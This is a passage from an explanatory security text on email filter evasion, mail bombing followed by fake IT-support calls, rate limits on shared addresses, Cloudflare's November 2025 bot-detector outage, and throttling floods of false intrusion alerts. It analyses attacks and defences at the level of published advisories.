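Legitimate emails also contain hidden content, so a filter that blocked every email with it would stop many newsletters. Honest senders hide a short preview text in the body so that it appears next to the subject in the inbox. They also include separate layouts for phones and computers, only one of which the recipient sees, and invisible tracking images that record when someone opens the message. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but it searched only emails that customers had reclassified, and its count included tracking images.

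Deleting hidden text from the filter's copy of an email does less harm, but the filter should score preview text instead of discarding it. Recipients see preview text in the inbox, so a spammer could put the bait there.

Zero-width characters also have legitimate uses. In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner separates parts of a word without a space, as in many verb forms. In several Indic scripts, joiners and non-joiners control how consonants combine. Many emoji also depend on a joiner, which can turn a woman and a laptop into a single picture of a woman at a computer. If the cleaner deletes all these characters, the filter receives misspelled Persian and broken emoji, and may make more errors for users whose emails contain them. Microsoft's first search rule had a similar problem, because the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain the same invisible characters as the loan emails.

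A narrower rule would delete zero-width characters only between Latin letters. The cleaner could also replace look-alike Cyrillic letters only in words that mix the two alphabets, which leaves Russian text intact. But "рау", written entirely in Cyrillic, looks like "pay" and would get past this second rule.

Spammers can also exploit differences between the cleaner and the real mail program. For example, a spammer can set a block's font size to zero and then restore it for a one-sentence sales pitch inside. A mail program shows the pitch, but a crude cleaner deletes it with the rest of the block. Mail programs also differ from one another. One CSS property hides text only in Outlook, so a message may have no single correct version for the filter to score.

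Rendering the message avoids some of these mistakes, but it takes time. If drawing a message and extracting its text takes one second, the 2.37 million messages from the loan campaign's busiest day would keep 28 processors running all day. The operator could render only the messages that faster checks leave uncertain, but if the padding makes those checks pass a message as clearly legitimate, the filter will never render it.

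## Mail bombs, shared addresses and the limits of rate limits

Some spammers pad a harmful email with harmless words. A mail bomber instead floods the victim's inbox with thousands of harmless emails to hide an important one. The attacker enters the victim's address in sign-up forms across the web, and the sites send newsletters, welcome messages and confirmation requests. The victim may then miss a warning from their bank, or accept help from a caller who claims to work in the IT department.

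### Thousands of emails, then a call from "IT support"

Mail bombing is old and cheap. Spamhaus' *Subscription Bombing* (2016) reported that in August 2016, bots attacked more than 100 government addresses by requesting over 1,000 mailing-list subscriptions a minute, making the mailboxes unusable for a long time. One well-known seller charges $15 for 5,000 messages and $30 for 20,000, according to the HIPAA Journal's *HPH Sector Warned About Email Bombing Attacks*.

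An attacker who has broken into an account can use a flood of email to hide the evidence. The US health department warned in HC3's *Defense and Mitigations from E-mail Bombing* (2024) that victims may miss important messages, including notices of sign-in attempts, changed contact details, payments and online orders.

In May 2024, criminals using the Black Basta ransomware began a campaign in which the flood was a pretext. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A joint US advisory, FBI, CISA, HHS and MS-ISAC's *#StopRansomware* (2024), describes these steps:

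1. Flood an employee's inbox, mostly with mail from legitimate websites.
2. Call the employee, pretend to be technical support and offer to stop the spam. From October 2024, the criminals also used Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service.
3. Ask the employee to download a remote-access tool, such as AnyDesk or Microsoft's Quick Assist.

The call typically comes 10 to 30 minutes after the flood starts, according to the security company Black Hills Information Security.

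The volumes in the table come from *Week 44* (2024), a bulletin from BACS, the Swiss government's cybersecurity office, and from three accounts of security companies' cases: xorlab's *From chaos to control*, Sophos' *Inside 3AM ransomware tactics and how to defend against real world attacks*, and Alger's (2025) report on Darktrace's research.

| Victim | Emails | Period | Emails a minute | Source |
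|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business user, autumn 2024 | not stated | not stated | 50 to 100 | BACS |
| Executive at a financial technology company, November 2024 | over 3,600 | 63 minutes | 57 | xorlab |
| Business user, late 2024 | over 3,000 | 45 minutes | 67 | Sophos |
| Business user, February 2025 | over 150 | under 5 minutes | over 30 | Alger |

These cases may be unusually large, since companies tend to publicise the worst ones. In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest analysed 24 real campaigns totalling 46,970 unwanted emails, or about 1,960 per campaign.

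Attackers increasingly combine a mail bomb with a fake support call. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* reports that the company documented more than 15 incidents between November 2024 and mid-January 2025 and later found over 55 attempts. The security company eSentire counted 14 times as many such incidents in 2025 as the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Account Compromise Surged 389% in 2025, Says eSentire*. The evidence for 2026 is mainly about the calls. Demboski's *Chaos in Teams vishing* reports that Sophos saw a sharp rise in cases involving fake support calls over Teams in January, with further jumps in March and May. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and attackers can make these calls without a mail bomb.

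### Why each message passes the filter

A spam filter that judges messages one at a time finds nothing wrong with these emails. Black Hills Information Security points out that each one is a real response from a real company, with valid authentication and a good sender reputation. In the Darktrace case, all of the about 150 messages got past the company's email gateway. The filter was arguably right to let each one through, because another person might have wanted the same newsletter.

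Reporting the messages as spam may do harm, because the reports count against the companies whose forms the attacker used and can cause the filter to misclassify ordinary newsletters.

The websites could stop much of the flood at its source. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs, makes it harder for bots to fill in sign-up forms. Many mailing lists also use confirmed opt-in, sending one confirmation request and nothing more until the recipient agrees. This prevents months of newsletters, but 3,000 lists would still send 3,000 confirmation requests. The victim also can't control how those websites design their forms.

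### Counting what one mailbox receives

The victim's mail provider can look for the flood instead of bad messages. It counts the emails that reach each mailbox within a certain period, called the window, and acts if the count is far above normal. One common measure is the z-score:

*z* = (emails in this window − usual number) ÷ standard deviation of the usual number

Suppose an employee normally receives 2 emails every five minutes, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 20 arrive in five minutes, *z* is 12, which is extremely unusual. For a customer-service mailbox that normally receives 18, with a standard deviation of 6, the same 20 emails would give a *z* of 0.3. The email security company Material Security uses this method and lets each customer adjust the threshold.

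Emails have to be counted per mailbox. A flood of 3,000 emails is a month's mail for someone who normally receives 100 a day, but it adds only 1.5% to the daily mail of a company that receives 200,000.

Other products use a fixed threshold. Sywulak's *Burst Detection* gives the recommended settings for the email filter INKY. If 20 messages reach one person within five minutes, INKY treats that person's incoming mail as part of a burst for the next five minutes and sends it to the junk folder.

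Suppose a flood of 60 emails a minute begins at 10:00. The filter reaches its threshold after 20 seconds, so about 20 unwanted emails stay in the inbox. Assume the continuing flood keeps renewing the five-minute period. At 10:12 the employee's bank sends a warning about a new payee, and the filter moves it to the junk folder, which has received about 700 other messages since 10:00. The employee can keep working, and a caller who offers to fix the inbox will be less convincing. But if the attacker wanted to hide the bank's warning, the filter has helped the attacker do so.

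INKY lets operators exempt known outside contacts and particular senders, so the bank's warning would reach the inbox if the bank were exempt. However, Sywulak also advises exempting newsletters, marketing tools and ticketing systems that legitimately send a lot of mail. Mail bombers use the same kinds of service, so a broad exemption could let part of the flood through.

A patient attacker can also stay below the threshold. At 19 emails every five minutes, including the victim's normal mail, the mailbox would receive 1,824 emails in an eight-hour day without triggering the filter. That is close to the average size of the campaigns that Payer and Wüest studied. A second, longer window would catch this attack, but it would also flag more people who had a busy day.

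### Microsoft's protection of 2025

Microsoft began rolling out mail-bombing protection in May 2025. Gandhi (2025) explains in *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365* that it tracks the volume of messages from different sources over different periods, and uses the sender's past behaviour and signs of spam in the content. It sends the excess messages to the junk folder unless the sender is on the user's safe list. The protection is on by default. Microsoft (2025) told administrators that it involved new AI or machine-learning capabilities, but did not explain what the system learns.

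Using several signals should work better than counting messages alone, because a bank that has written to a customer for years has a different history from a shop that has never written before. But Gandhi does not give the thresholds or say how many wanted messages the system moves to the junk folder.

Microsoft reported blocking an average of 20,000 to 30,000 messages a day across 200 to 300 users. That is about 100 messages per user, far below the thousands in the incidents above. Many floods may be small or spread over several days, or the system may be catching only part of each one. The figures don't show which explanation is correct.

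*Protection against multi-modal attacks with Microsoft Defender* (birchj, 2025) presented Microsoft's new alerts, which link email floods to fake Teams calls, as a way to disrupt attacks in real time. In the comments below the announcement, one customer wrote that Microsoft had neither detected nor blocked two attacks on their organisation, and that an alert had arrived eight hours after a flood and a fake call. That delay is serious because most of the fake support calls that Demboski studied lasted about two minutes, and in one incident the attackers went from first access to ransomware in less than 17 hours.

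### When the mailbox stops accepting mail

Microsoft's Exchange Online also has a much cruder limit of 3,600 messages an hour for each mailbox. Once a mailbox exceeds it, the service rejects all mail from the internet until the limit resets an hour later, according to Microsoft's *Mailboxes exceeding receiving limits report in the new EAC in Exchange Online*. The senders get a notice that their messages were not delivered. Microsoft announced this stricter enforcement in 2021.

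Once reached, this limit blocks legitimate mail too, which may help the attacker. A flood of 100 emails a minute, the top of the range in the Swiss case, would reach it in 36 minutes, and the messages would cost about $15 at the prices above. A bank's warning would then bounce, so the attacker would not need to hide it, and the bounce notice might go to an automated address that nobody reads. The executive in the xorlab case received about 3,430 emails an hour, just under the limit.

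A second limit applies to each pair of sender and recipient. It can stop a faulty program that keeps sending the same report, but it does little against a mail bomb. The flood in the Darktrace case came from 107 domains, which sent an average of about 1.4 emails each.

Zendesk, which runs customer-support systems for other businesses, had the same problem in October 2025. Some of its customers let anyone open a support ticket under any email address, and the system automatically sent a confirmation to that address. Attackers used this to send the journalist Brian Krebs thousands of messages with threatening or insulting subject lines in a few hours. Zendesk told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it had rate limits, but that the attack was "distributed, many-against-one". If 300 companies each allow ten tickets for one address, the victim can receive 3,000 emails without any company exceeding its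 limit. Zendesk advised its customers to require verification before accepting tickets, but this makes it harder for people without an account to ask for help.

### Slowing an attacker's experiments

Rate limits on each source can still slow a flood from a single sender. They can also slow an attacker who tests a filter to find out what it accepts, and Bursztein emphasises this use. His example is a website that asks users to solve a CAPTCHA if they post too often.

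If a naive Bayes spam filter accepts only 100 messages a day from each sender, Lowd and Meek's word-testing attack takes 31 days to find enough words that help spam get past the filter, and 620 days to find the best ones. The filter may retrain several times before either search ends, and the words found early may no longer work.

An attacker with 100 senders could finish the first search within a day and the second within a week. Bursztein says rate limits have the side effect of encouraging attackers to create fake accounts and use hijacked computers. He blames the widespread use of rate limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses. Limits on how much training data each source can contribute create the same incentive.

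This market has since grown large. KrebsOnSecurity's *Aisuru Botnet Shifts from DDoS to Residential Proxies* (2025) describes a botnet whose operators rent out hundreds of thousands of infected household devices. Customers can route traffic through these devices so that it appears to come from ordinary homes.

### Two hundred people and one allowance

Suppose a website accepts at most 100 requests a minute from each internet address and refuses the rest.

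| Source of traffic | Requests from each address | Total requests a minute | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bot | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| 200 people who share an address | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 bots with separate addresses | 50 | 50,000 | 0 |

The limit stops most of the first bot's traffic. It also rejects half of the requests from the 200 people who share an address, although each person sent only one. The 1,000 bots send 500 times as much traffic as the first bot was allowed to, and none of their requests are rejected. If the site blocks an address entirely after it exceeds the limit, all 200 people lose access.

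Raising or lowering the limit doesn't solve this. A limit of 200 would admit everyone in the shared group, but would let the 1,000 bots send up to 200,000 requests a minute. A limit of 40 would still admit 40,000 of the bots' 50,000 requests, and would refuse 160 of the 200 people.

Sharing on this scale is common because the older internet address system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Internet providers therefore use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT) to put many customers behind one public address. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. The newer system, IPv6, has far more addresses, but its adoption has been slow. It also requires a different kind of rate limit, because a single home connection can usually choose from an enormous block of addresses.

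### Cloudflare's study of shared addresses

Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for many websites, studied the problem in 2025. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, first had to find addresses that providers were sharing, since nothing in a web request reveals this. They used several kinds of evidence:

- **Network paths.** More than 9,000 test devices around the world traced the route to their own public address. If the route contained an address from a range reserved for CGNAT, the device was probably behind a shared address.
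- **Public records.** Some providers give their equipment names that contain terms such as "cgnat". Because such records can be out of date, the researchers checked them against customer and market reports.
- **VPNs and proxies.** These services also combine many users' traffic, so the researchers collected their addresses as a separate category from public directories and by subscribing to several services.

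This produced labels for over 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN or proxy addresses and almost 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. The researchers then trained a classifier on a 1% sample of web requests. The most useful clue was variety, because a thousand people sharing an address use more kinds of browser and visit more unrelated websites than a single busy bot usually does. The classifier also used data from neighbouring addresses, because providers tend to use whole blocks for CGNAT.

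The classifier was right 98% of the time on blocks of addresses it had not trained on. Always answering "single subscriber" would have been right about 70% of the time. Accuracy may be lower for providers that leave no trace in public records, since the researchers had fewer ways to label those providers' addresses.

The researchers found that Cloudflare's bot detector labeled 7% of requests from the average CGNAT address as coming from bots, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. The medians were almost the same, at 4.8% and 4.7%. Yet Cloudflare and its customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often. The bot labels are Cloudflare's own estimates, and some of the limits may have stopped real attacks, but bot activity does not explain the difference.

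The threefold figure also counts addresses rather than people, and a limit on one CGNAT address can affect hundreds or thousands of users. Many of these users live in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, because organisations in North America and Europe received most of the large blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago. Africa had the most distinct browser types per shared address, which suggests that more people share each address there.

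If a website's operators know that an address is shared, they can give it a higher limit. In the example above, a limit of 1,000 requests a minute would admit all 200 people. It would also admit a bot behind the same address that sent 500, so the operators still need a way to tell one heavy user from many light ones.

### Accounts, challenges and anonymous tokens

**Limits per account** solve the problem for people who have signed in. Each of the 200 people would have a separate allowance, as would a bot with one account. This takes little extra work if the site already has accounts. But these limits cannot protect a page that people use before they sign in, such as a newsletter form or the sign-up page itself. Okta's *Wide-scale, opportunistic SMS pumping attacks target customer sign-up pages* (2025) describes attackers who created accounts with disposable email addresses, added phone numbers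 they controlled and had the sites send text messages to those numbers. A site can make accounts harder to create by requiring a phone number or an identity document, but this excludes people who don't have one or don't want to reveal who they are.

**Challenges** let people continue after they exceed a limit. If the site shows a CAPTCHA instead of refusing the 100 surplus requests, and each takes ten seconds to solve, the people behind the shared address spend a total of 17 minutes on puzzles for every minute of browsing. That is better than losing access, but it still burdens people who share addresses. Picture puzzles can exclude blind users, and legitimate automated programs can't respond to challenges. Attackers can pay people to solve the puzzles or use AI models, so a challenge mainly makes each request more expensive rather than preventing abuse.

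**Anonymous tokens** let a person pass a check once and then prove it to many websites without revealing who they are. One version uses a blind signature, which works like this:

1. The user passes a check by an issuer, for example by solving a challenge or using a device the issuer recognises.
2. The user's browser picks a random number *t* and disguises it with another random number *r*. It sends the issuer H(*t*)·*r*^*e* mod *N*, where H is a hash function and *e* and *N* are the issuer's public key.
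3. The issuer signs this with its private key *d* and returns H(*t*)^*d*·*r* mod *N*. The browser divides by *r*, which leaves a valid signature on *t*.
4. The browser gives *t* and the signature to a website. The site checks the signature with the public key and makes sure that nobody has used *t* before.

The issuer never saw *t*, so it cannot connect the visit to the person who passed the check. It can still limit abuse by capping how many tokens each person or device gets a day. The 200 people behind one address would then have separate allowances without needing accounts on the website.

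The main drawback is that websites and browsers have to support the system and rely on the issuer's judgement. If the issuer accepts only recent phones from large manufacturers, people with old or unusual devices get no tokens and go back to sharing one address's allowance. If it accepts almost any device, an attacker who controls 1,000 hijacked phones may collect 1,000 allowances.

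## The oversized data file that stopped Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 was an accident, not an attack. The company's own systems had produced a malformed data file for the machine-learning filter that detects bots. The software that read the file checked its size but had no safe way to handle one that was too big. Cloudflare estimates that about 20% of websites use its services, and many of them showed visitors an error page for roughly three hours.

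### From a permissions change to error pages

A machine-learning model helps Cloudflare give each request to a customer's website a bot score from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). Website owners write rules that block or challenge requests with low scores. A feature file lists the traits the model uses to evaluate requests. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once so that the model could keep up with new bots.

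Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, described what went wrong. Prince is Cloudflare's chief executive.

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions on the database. Until then, a user who asked for a table's columns saw only those in a database called "default". The change also revealed the underlying tables, which are in a second database.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name, without saying which database it meant. It now returned the columns of the underlying tables too, so the file contained many duplicate features.
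3. To save time, the bot detector reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. It normally uses about 60, but the bad file had more than 200.
4. The software detected this and produced an error. The code that should have handled the error assumed there would never be one, so the program stopped and visitors got an error page.

Prince writes that the file doubled in size and that the query returned more than twice as many rows, but gives no exact counts. Doubling 60 features would produce only 120, so the account does not fully explain how the file passed the limit.

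The outage began at 11:20 according to Prince's main text, or at 11:28 according to the timeline below it. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) saw failures from about 11:30. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally at 17:06. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining why this was an hour shorter than the time from 11:20 to 14:30.

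### Error pages on one system, zeros on the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles each request. Both versions received the bad file. The new one returned errors for any traffic that depended on the bot detector, while the old one kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

According to Cloudflare's customer page *Bot scores*, zero means that the system has not computed a score, and does not indicate whether the visitor is human. The page classes 1 as automated and 2 to 29 as likely automated, so a customer might block every score below 30, including zero. During the outage, customers with such rules blocked people as well as bots. A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have let everyone in.

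The old proxy did less damage, because customers who didn't use bot scores in their rules noticed nothing. At 13:05, engineers moved two internal services back to it, which reduced errors. But its failure may have been harder to recognise than an error page, because a blocked visitor looks like the result of a rule working correctly.

Many customers could not correct their rules either. Logging in to Cloudflare's control panel required Turnstile, the company's alternative to a CAPTCHA, and Turnstile had failed too. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the control panel until about 15:30.

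### Why it looked like an attack

The permissions change reached the database cluster gradually. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part of the cluster that already had the change, and a good file otherwise. With half the cluster changed, for example, each new file had an even chance of being bad, so the network might fail for ten minutes, recover for five and fail again. Prince calls this very unusual for an internal error. It looked more like a flood that an attacker was turning on and off. Once the whole cluster had changed, every file was bad and the failures became constant.

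Two other things suggested an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs entirely outside its own network, happened to go down at the same time. The company had also recently faced very large floods from the Aisuru botnet, and staff worried that this was another one.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident until 13:37 that the feature file was the cause. Until then, they tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, neither of which could repair the bad file. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making new feature files, then manually put an old, working file into the queue and restarted the proxy.

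### What input validation would have checked

The 200-feature limit was a sensible form of input validation because it kept a faulty file from using unlimited memory. It correctly detected the bad file, but validation also needs a response, such as rejecting the file and keeping the previous one. The system had no such response, so otherwise harmless duplicates caused an outage by pushing the file over the limit.

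A reader of Krebs on Security suggested that the software should have cut the list off at 200 features. That would have prevented the crash, but the query sorted features by name, so cutting the list could have removed features late in the alphabet while keeping duplicates of earlier ones. The model might then have produced wrong scores without any warning.

Four checks before release would have been safer:

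- **Row count.** Compare the number of features with the usual number as well as the maximum. If a file normally has about 60, one with 120 deserves attention even though it fits in memory.
- **Duplicates.** Reject any file that lists the same feature twice. This would have caught the November error directly, whatever the size of the file.
- **Schema.** Check that the file contains exactly the features the model expects, with the right types and in the right order.
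- **Score distribution.** Load the file on a test machine, score a sample of recent traffic, and compare the results with those from the previous file. This is the slowest check, but it can catch a correctly formed file with the wrong contents. It would also have revealed the old proxy's zeros.

The checks have to match the software that will read the file. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, even though it had passed a validator. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the validator checked the update against 21 inputs, while the program that used it received only 20. The program crashed when it tried to read the 21st, which was past the end of its data.

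Before the outage, Cloudflare took more care with its models than with the feature file. In *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (2024), Means explained that the company released new bot models in stages and compared each with its predecessor on different kinds of traffic. Monitoring once showed that an update was flagging home users as bots, and engineers reversed it before it reached most data centres. The feature file came from Cloudflare's own database and skipped these stages. After the outage, Prince promised to treat such internal files as strictly as data from users.

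### Wrong internal data at another company

Mistakes like this are common in large networks. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied reports on all major outages over five years in a large cloud provider's network. More than a third began with wrong data reaching the program that decides how to route traffic. In one case, faulty software built a map of the network before all the routers had replied, leaving out roughly a third of the capacity. The routing program checked only that the map and each region were not empty, so it accepted the map and slowed down traffic that the network could easily have carried.

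Stricter fixed limits can also reject correct data, such as an accurate network map after a disaster disables many routers at once. Krentsel and colleagues' system, CrossCheck, therefore compares the data with separate measurements from the routers. For example, the number of bytes that one router sends over a link should match the number that arrives at the other end. If only a few counters disagree, a router is probably faulty, but disagreement along whole routes probably means that the routing program received wrong data.

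CrossCheck ran alongside a live network for four weeks. It detected the only known wrong input and raised no false alarms in normal operation. One incident is weak evidence of how many wrong inputs it would miss, but in simulations it caught every case in which traffic estimates were off by 5% or more.

A bot detector's feature file has no equivalent of bytes sent and received, but it could be compared with a separate record, the list of features used to train the model.

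Krentsel and colleagues wanted almost no false alarms, because frequent ones from a check that runs every few minutes can quickly exhaust the staff. A file rebuilt every five minutes has 288 versions a day, so a check that wrongly rejects 1% of them would make about three mistakes a day. If the filter keeps the previous file, each mistake leaves it five minutes out of date, and nobody needs to intervene. But if engineers permanently add 20 features, a strict row-count check will reject every new file until somebody updates the check.

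### Fail closed, fail open or fail stale

Suppose a shop's website receives 100,000 requests an hour, 20,000 of them from bots. Its filter normally catches 90% of the bots and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the people. For the table, we assume that keeping the previous file when a bad one arrives lowers the share of bots caught to 85%.

| Response | Human requests blocked per hour | Bot requests admitted per hour |
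|---|---|---|
| No fault | 400 | 2,000 |
| Fail closed | 80,000 | 0 |
| Fail open | 0 | 20,000 |
| Fail stale | 400 | 3,000 |

**Failing closed** is the traditional choice in security. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and argues that it may no longer be enough for systems such as cars and planes. Failing closed still makes sense for a login check. Cloudflare Access, which controls entry to companies' internal applications, also failed on 18 November, and nobody whose login failed got into an application. But if a bot score fails closed, most of the people it shuts out have done nothing suspicious. Failing closed also lets anyone who can break the filter take the website offline.

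**Failing open** keeps the site available but removes the protection. Some customers did this manually during the outage by directing visitors around Cloudflare. Krebs on Security (2025) quoted Aaron Turner of IANS Research as saying that several high-profile sites did so for about eight hours, longer than the outage itself. Attackers could see the change in public internet records and might have taken advantage of it. One company Turner was advising saw a huge increase in logged activity and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. Turner did not report any confirmed break-ins, so the harm is unknown.

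**Failing stale** is usually the best choice for a filter that updates every few minutes, since a file from five minutes ago is nearly as good as a new one. Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage this way, but they had to do it by hand. *Code Orange* estimated that with a validated default in the software, Cloudflare would, at worst, have gone without the latest fine-tuning of its bot models.

A stale filter can become a problem if nobody notices that it has stopped updating, because it won't adapt as bots change. An attacker who can make every new file fail validation could keep the filter out of date. The operator should therefore set an alarm for the age of the file. Failing stale also requires a working earlier version, which a newly installed server may not have, so the operator still has to choose between failing open and failing closed for that case.

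### A second outage, and the repairs

Cloudflare had not finished its repairs when another change failed on 5 December 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released this change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a different system that updates the whole network within seconds.

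The old proxy skipped the tool's rules as intended, but then looked for results that didn't exist. It returned errors for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. This time the new proxy had no problem. Engineers had used the emergency off switch safely many times, but never on this type of rule.

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the work needed to prevent both outages. A system called Snapstone now releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if something goes wrong. It can handle data files like the one that failed in November. If the bot detector cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one, or fails open if there is none. For other products, engineers chose between failing open and failing closed by asking whether reduced service would be better than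 none.

Cloudflare also barred its programmers from using the shortcut that stopped the new proxy, except in tests and build scripts, and now requires every service to check that the systems it depends on are in the expected state. AI tools review all code for violations. The company expects that a repeat of the November error would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible for a crash, which shows up at once, but a file that slightly worsens the scores for one type of browser could pass through several stages before it is detected.

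### What a slower rollout costs

Cloudflare originally sent out feature files instantly because bots change quickly. Any delay in a rollout leaves an old model running against new attacks. Cloudflare's *Yandex outage* (2026) describes a recent example, in which malicious bots moved to other networks when strikes hit the Russian company's data centres.

The harm from delaying an update depends on how often attackers change their methods. Suppose a staged rollout takes one hour. If an attacker switches tools every three days, the delay gives each tool one extra hour out of 72, or 1.4% of its useful life. If the attacker switches every two hours, the delay is half of each tool's useful life. Pope, in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, a Cloudflare announcement from August 2026, says attackers improve their tools in days. Verdict, reporting on the same product, says hours or minutes. If days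 are typical, an hour's delay is worth accepting to avoid another outage like the one in November.

Checking for crashes can take less than an hour. In 2024 Cloudflare handled more than 55 million requests a second, so a test on 1% of its traffic would cover 33 million requests in one minute. Finding a small rise in false positives takes longer because the operator has to wait for evidence, such as how many visitors solve a challenge.

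In one part of its network, Cloudflare sends updates to free customers first and to the most critical groups more slowly. This order protects important websites from faulty updates, but if Cloudflare released bot defences in the same order, those websites would also wait longest for protection against a new attack.

Cloudflare now updates its model more often and releases new versions more safely. Earlier versions came out months or years apart, while the one Pope describes retrains continuously on live traffic. Each new version first goes through a silent trial, like the one Bursztein recommends for mail filters, and does not go live if it would treat real people worse. The trial takes a few hours, which is little delay compared with the months customers used to wait for a new model. Pope also plans to let the model learn from customers' reports of wrongly scored visitors, which would give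 attackers another way to give it false labels.

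## Floods of false alerts, and throttling them

A faulty file stopped Cloudflare's bot detector. An attacker can also make a working intrusion detector useless by setting off more alerts than the staff can read. In March 2001 the US National Infrastructure Protection Center warned about Stick, an unreleased program that automated this attack. SANS (2001), a security training organisation, reported that Stick's author had already given the code to the National Security Agency. In an announcement that Klemencic (2001) forwarded to a mailing list in *Statefull inspection on IDS*, the author promised to withhold the tool for a month or two so that detector makers could adapt.

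### Traffic made to match the rules

Stick and a similar tool called Snot targeted Snort, a free intrusion detector. People wrote Snort's rules rather than training it on data. Each rule was a signature of a known attack, such as a particular sequence of bytes sent to a particular port. The rules were public, so a program could read them and produce harmless packets that matched. *Fun with Packets*, by Stick's author, Giovanni, describes more than 450 alarms within two seconds, from addresses all over the internet. The computer running the detector was too busy to respond to the command that should have stopped it.

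Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, list three ways in which such a flood does harm:

1. The alerts fill the detector's storage, so it can't record anything else.
2. The detector can't send alerts fast enough, so it loses some or stops working.
3. The analysts receive so many false alerts that they can't find the real ones.

Better hardware helps with the first two. Giovanni targeted the third, arguing that organisations hire only enough people to handle the normal number of alarms.

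An attacker can also work slowly. *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, by Patton, Yurcik and Doss, warns that an attacker could trigger the same harmless alert repeatedly until staff dismiss it as a false positive, and then carry out a real attack that triggers the same alert. The researchers wrote their own tool, which could set off almost all of Snort's rules. They tested it on Snort but did not test how analysts would respond to the alerts.

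Having no published signatures to copy gives a learned detector only limited protection against floods of false alerts. An attacker can still flood an anomaly detector, because unusual traffic is easy to produce. Even if nobody can fool the learned detector, its alerts often go into the same queue as those from written rules. If Snort adds 60,000 false alerts to that queue, analysts have to find a malware classifier's correct alert among them.

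The flood may also mistrain a filter. Many organisations now use learned filters to remove false alerts before anyone reads them. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that these filters commonly train on analysts' past decisions. When analysts dismiss thousands of fake alerts of one type, they therefore create labels that train the filter to suppress that type. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of such filters in production seldom report defences against deliberate manipulation.

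### Checking that a connection exists

The first defence was a form of input validation. Most internet traffic uses TCP, in which two computers exchange three short messages before they send any data. Tedesco and Aickelin, in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, compare this exchange to dialling a number and waiting for somebody to answer. Stick sent its packets without the exchange, like a caller who picks up the receiver and starts talking. It also forged its source addresses, so any reply would have gone to the wrong computer.

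Snort 1.8, released in July 2001, tracked connections and could limit its TCP alerts to connections that both sides had taken part in. According to a post on the Snort mailing list, Snort completely ignored TCP traffic from Stick and Snot when this option was on.

An attacker can still trigger alerts by making real connections, but each alert then takes at least three packets instead of one and requires a computer on the network that will answer. A firewall can block many such connections, but a public web server has to accept them.

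The check doesn't work for UDP and ICMP, which carry things like name lookups and pings, because they have no connections to verify. Some real attacks also need only a single packet, so the rules that detect them can't wait for a connection. In 2002 a user of the Snort mailing list still got most of the alerts Snot triggered with the option switched on, and another user asked whether those were ICMP and UDP alerts.

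Validation can also cause false negatives, because a busy detector that misses the opening messages of a genuine connection may ignore an attack inside it. The extra code also created a security risk. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that a flaw in Snort's connection-tracking module could let an attacker take over a computer running Snort just by sending malicious traffic past it. It advised sites that couldn't upgrade to disable the module, but doing so also removed their protection against Stick.

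Operators still have to set this check up correctly. Cisco's *State-Related TCP Exploits*, part of its firewall manual, still warns that packets from Stick and Snot will trigger any rule that doesn't require an established connection.

### A bucket of 50 tokens

The second defence limits the alerts themselves. A token bucket is a rate limit that allows short bursts. It has a size and a refill rate. Tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and each alert uses up one token to pass. An alert that finds the bucket empty is surplus. Starting with a full bucket, the most that can pass in a given time is

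alerts passed = bucket size + refill rate × time

Suppose the bucket holds 50 tokens and gains one a second. An attacker sends 100 alerts a second for ten minutes, or 60,000 in total. The first 50 alerts pass in about half a second, and then one passes each second, so about 50 + 600 = 650 pass. At one minute per alert, reading them takes about 11 hours, instead of 1,000 hours for all 60,000.

If a real attack sets off an alert during the flood and that alert looks like the rest, it has about a 1% chance of being among the 650, so the bucket suppresses about 99% of such alerts for as long as the flood lasts. Ndichu and colleagues report that learned alert filters in production typically aim to suppress fewer than 2% of real alerts.

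The operator can instead use a separate bucket, with the same settings, for each type of alert or each source address.

| Buckets | How the attacker floods them | False alerts that pass | A real alert during the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | Any method | 650 | 1% chance of passing |
| One per alert type | One type | 650 | Passes if it is another type |
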